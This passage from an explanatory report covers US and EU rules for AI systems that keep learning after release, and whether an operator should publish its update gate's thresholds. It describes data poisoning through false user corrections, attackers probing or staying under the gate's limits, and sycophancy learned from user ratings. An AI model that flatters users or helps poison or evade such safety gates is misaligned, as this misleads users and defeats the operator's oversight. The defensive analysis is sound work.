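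Broader US guidance is still unfinished. The FDA published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their lives in January 2025, and in October 2026 it made finishing that guidance a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026 it also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

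### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. An assistant that answers questions about parcels would not normally count as high-risk, but the status of general-purpose assistants is less certain. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft guidance from the European Commission would treat a multi-purpose system as high-risk unless its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently rule out high-risk uses.

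The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This would cover sycophancy that a model learns from user ratings. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

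Like the FDA, the EU doesn't specify how much performance loss is acceptable. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, which gives auditors a figure to compare later versions with. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions, so a company can't assume that passing its own gate will satisfy them.

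Article 12 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for the invented company, whose cumulative cap runs for a year, because an auditor would need every decision since the anchor. The logs also concern the system's operation, so complying with Article 12 would not necessarily produce a record of the gate's decisions.

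Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. It is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define this threshold in percentage points. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A well-documented gate therefore has legal value, since it can help show that an update stayed within the plan.

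None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the final law as Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists logging among the requirements with a grace period.

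### Publishing thresholds

Regulators let operators set their own degradation limits, so outsiders can judge a limit only if the operator publishes it. Cursor, for example, hasn't published its threshold. If operators published their tolerance and cap, customers could compare companies, researchers could check whether a test was large enough to support the promise, and anyone could notice when either number changed.

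The argument for keeping the threshold secret is that attackers could use a published one to learn how much loss the gate allows. How much this helps them depends on the attack. The false corrections about opened headphones barely changed the invented assistant's overall score, so that attacker did not need to know the exact limit. Someone trying to make the assistant worse at everything would benefit more, because they could aim for a small loss each week. The cumulative cap limits that strategy even if the attacker knows the cap.

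Secrecy also weakens over time, because an attacker can submit a correction, wait a week and ask the assistant about it to see whether the update went out. Each attempt reveals little, since the attacker doesn't know what else was in the batch, but a patient attacker can make many attempts.

Details of the topic tests are more useful to an attacker than the overall tolerance. The invented company could divide its information like this:

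| Information | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerances, cumulative cap and date of the anchor | Yes | Outsiders can hold the company to them, and targeted attackers gain little |
| Numbers of updates, blocks and overrides | Yes | They show whether the gate ever stops anything |
| Results of seeded trials, by broad kind of harm | Yes, after fixing any weakness | They are the best evidence that the gate works |
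| Test questions | No | Attackers could protect their scores on exactly those questions |
| Group sizes and error counts that trigger a topic review | No | Attackers could stay just below them |
| Number of failures that triggers a freeze | No | Attackers could use it to stop all learning |

The official texts also tend to favor openness. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that public summaries of a device include the performance requirements that updates must meet, leaving out trade secrets and confidential commercial information where appropriate.

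The auditor should see everything in the table, including what the company keeps from the public. The company can also publish the hash of its full rule now and the rule itself a year later, so that outsiders can check that the rule didn't change. Before hashing the file, the company should add a long random string to it. Otherwise, an attacker who could guess the wording might try every plausible threshold until one produced the published hash.
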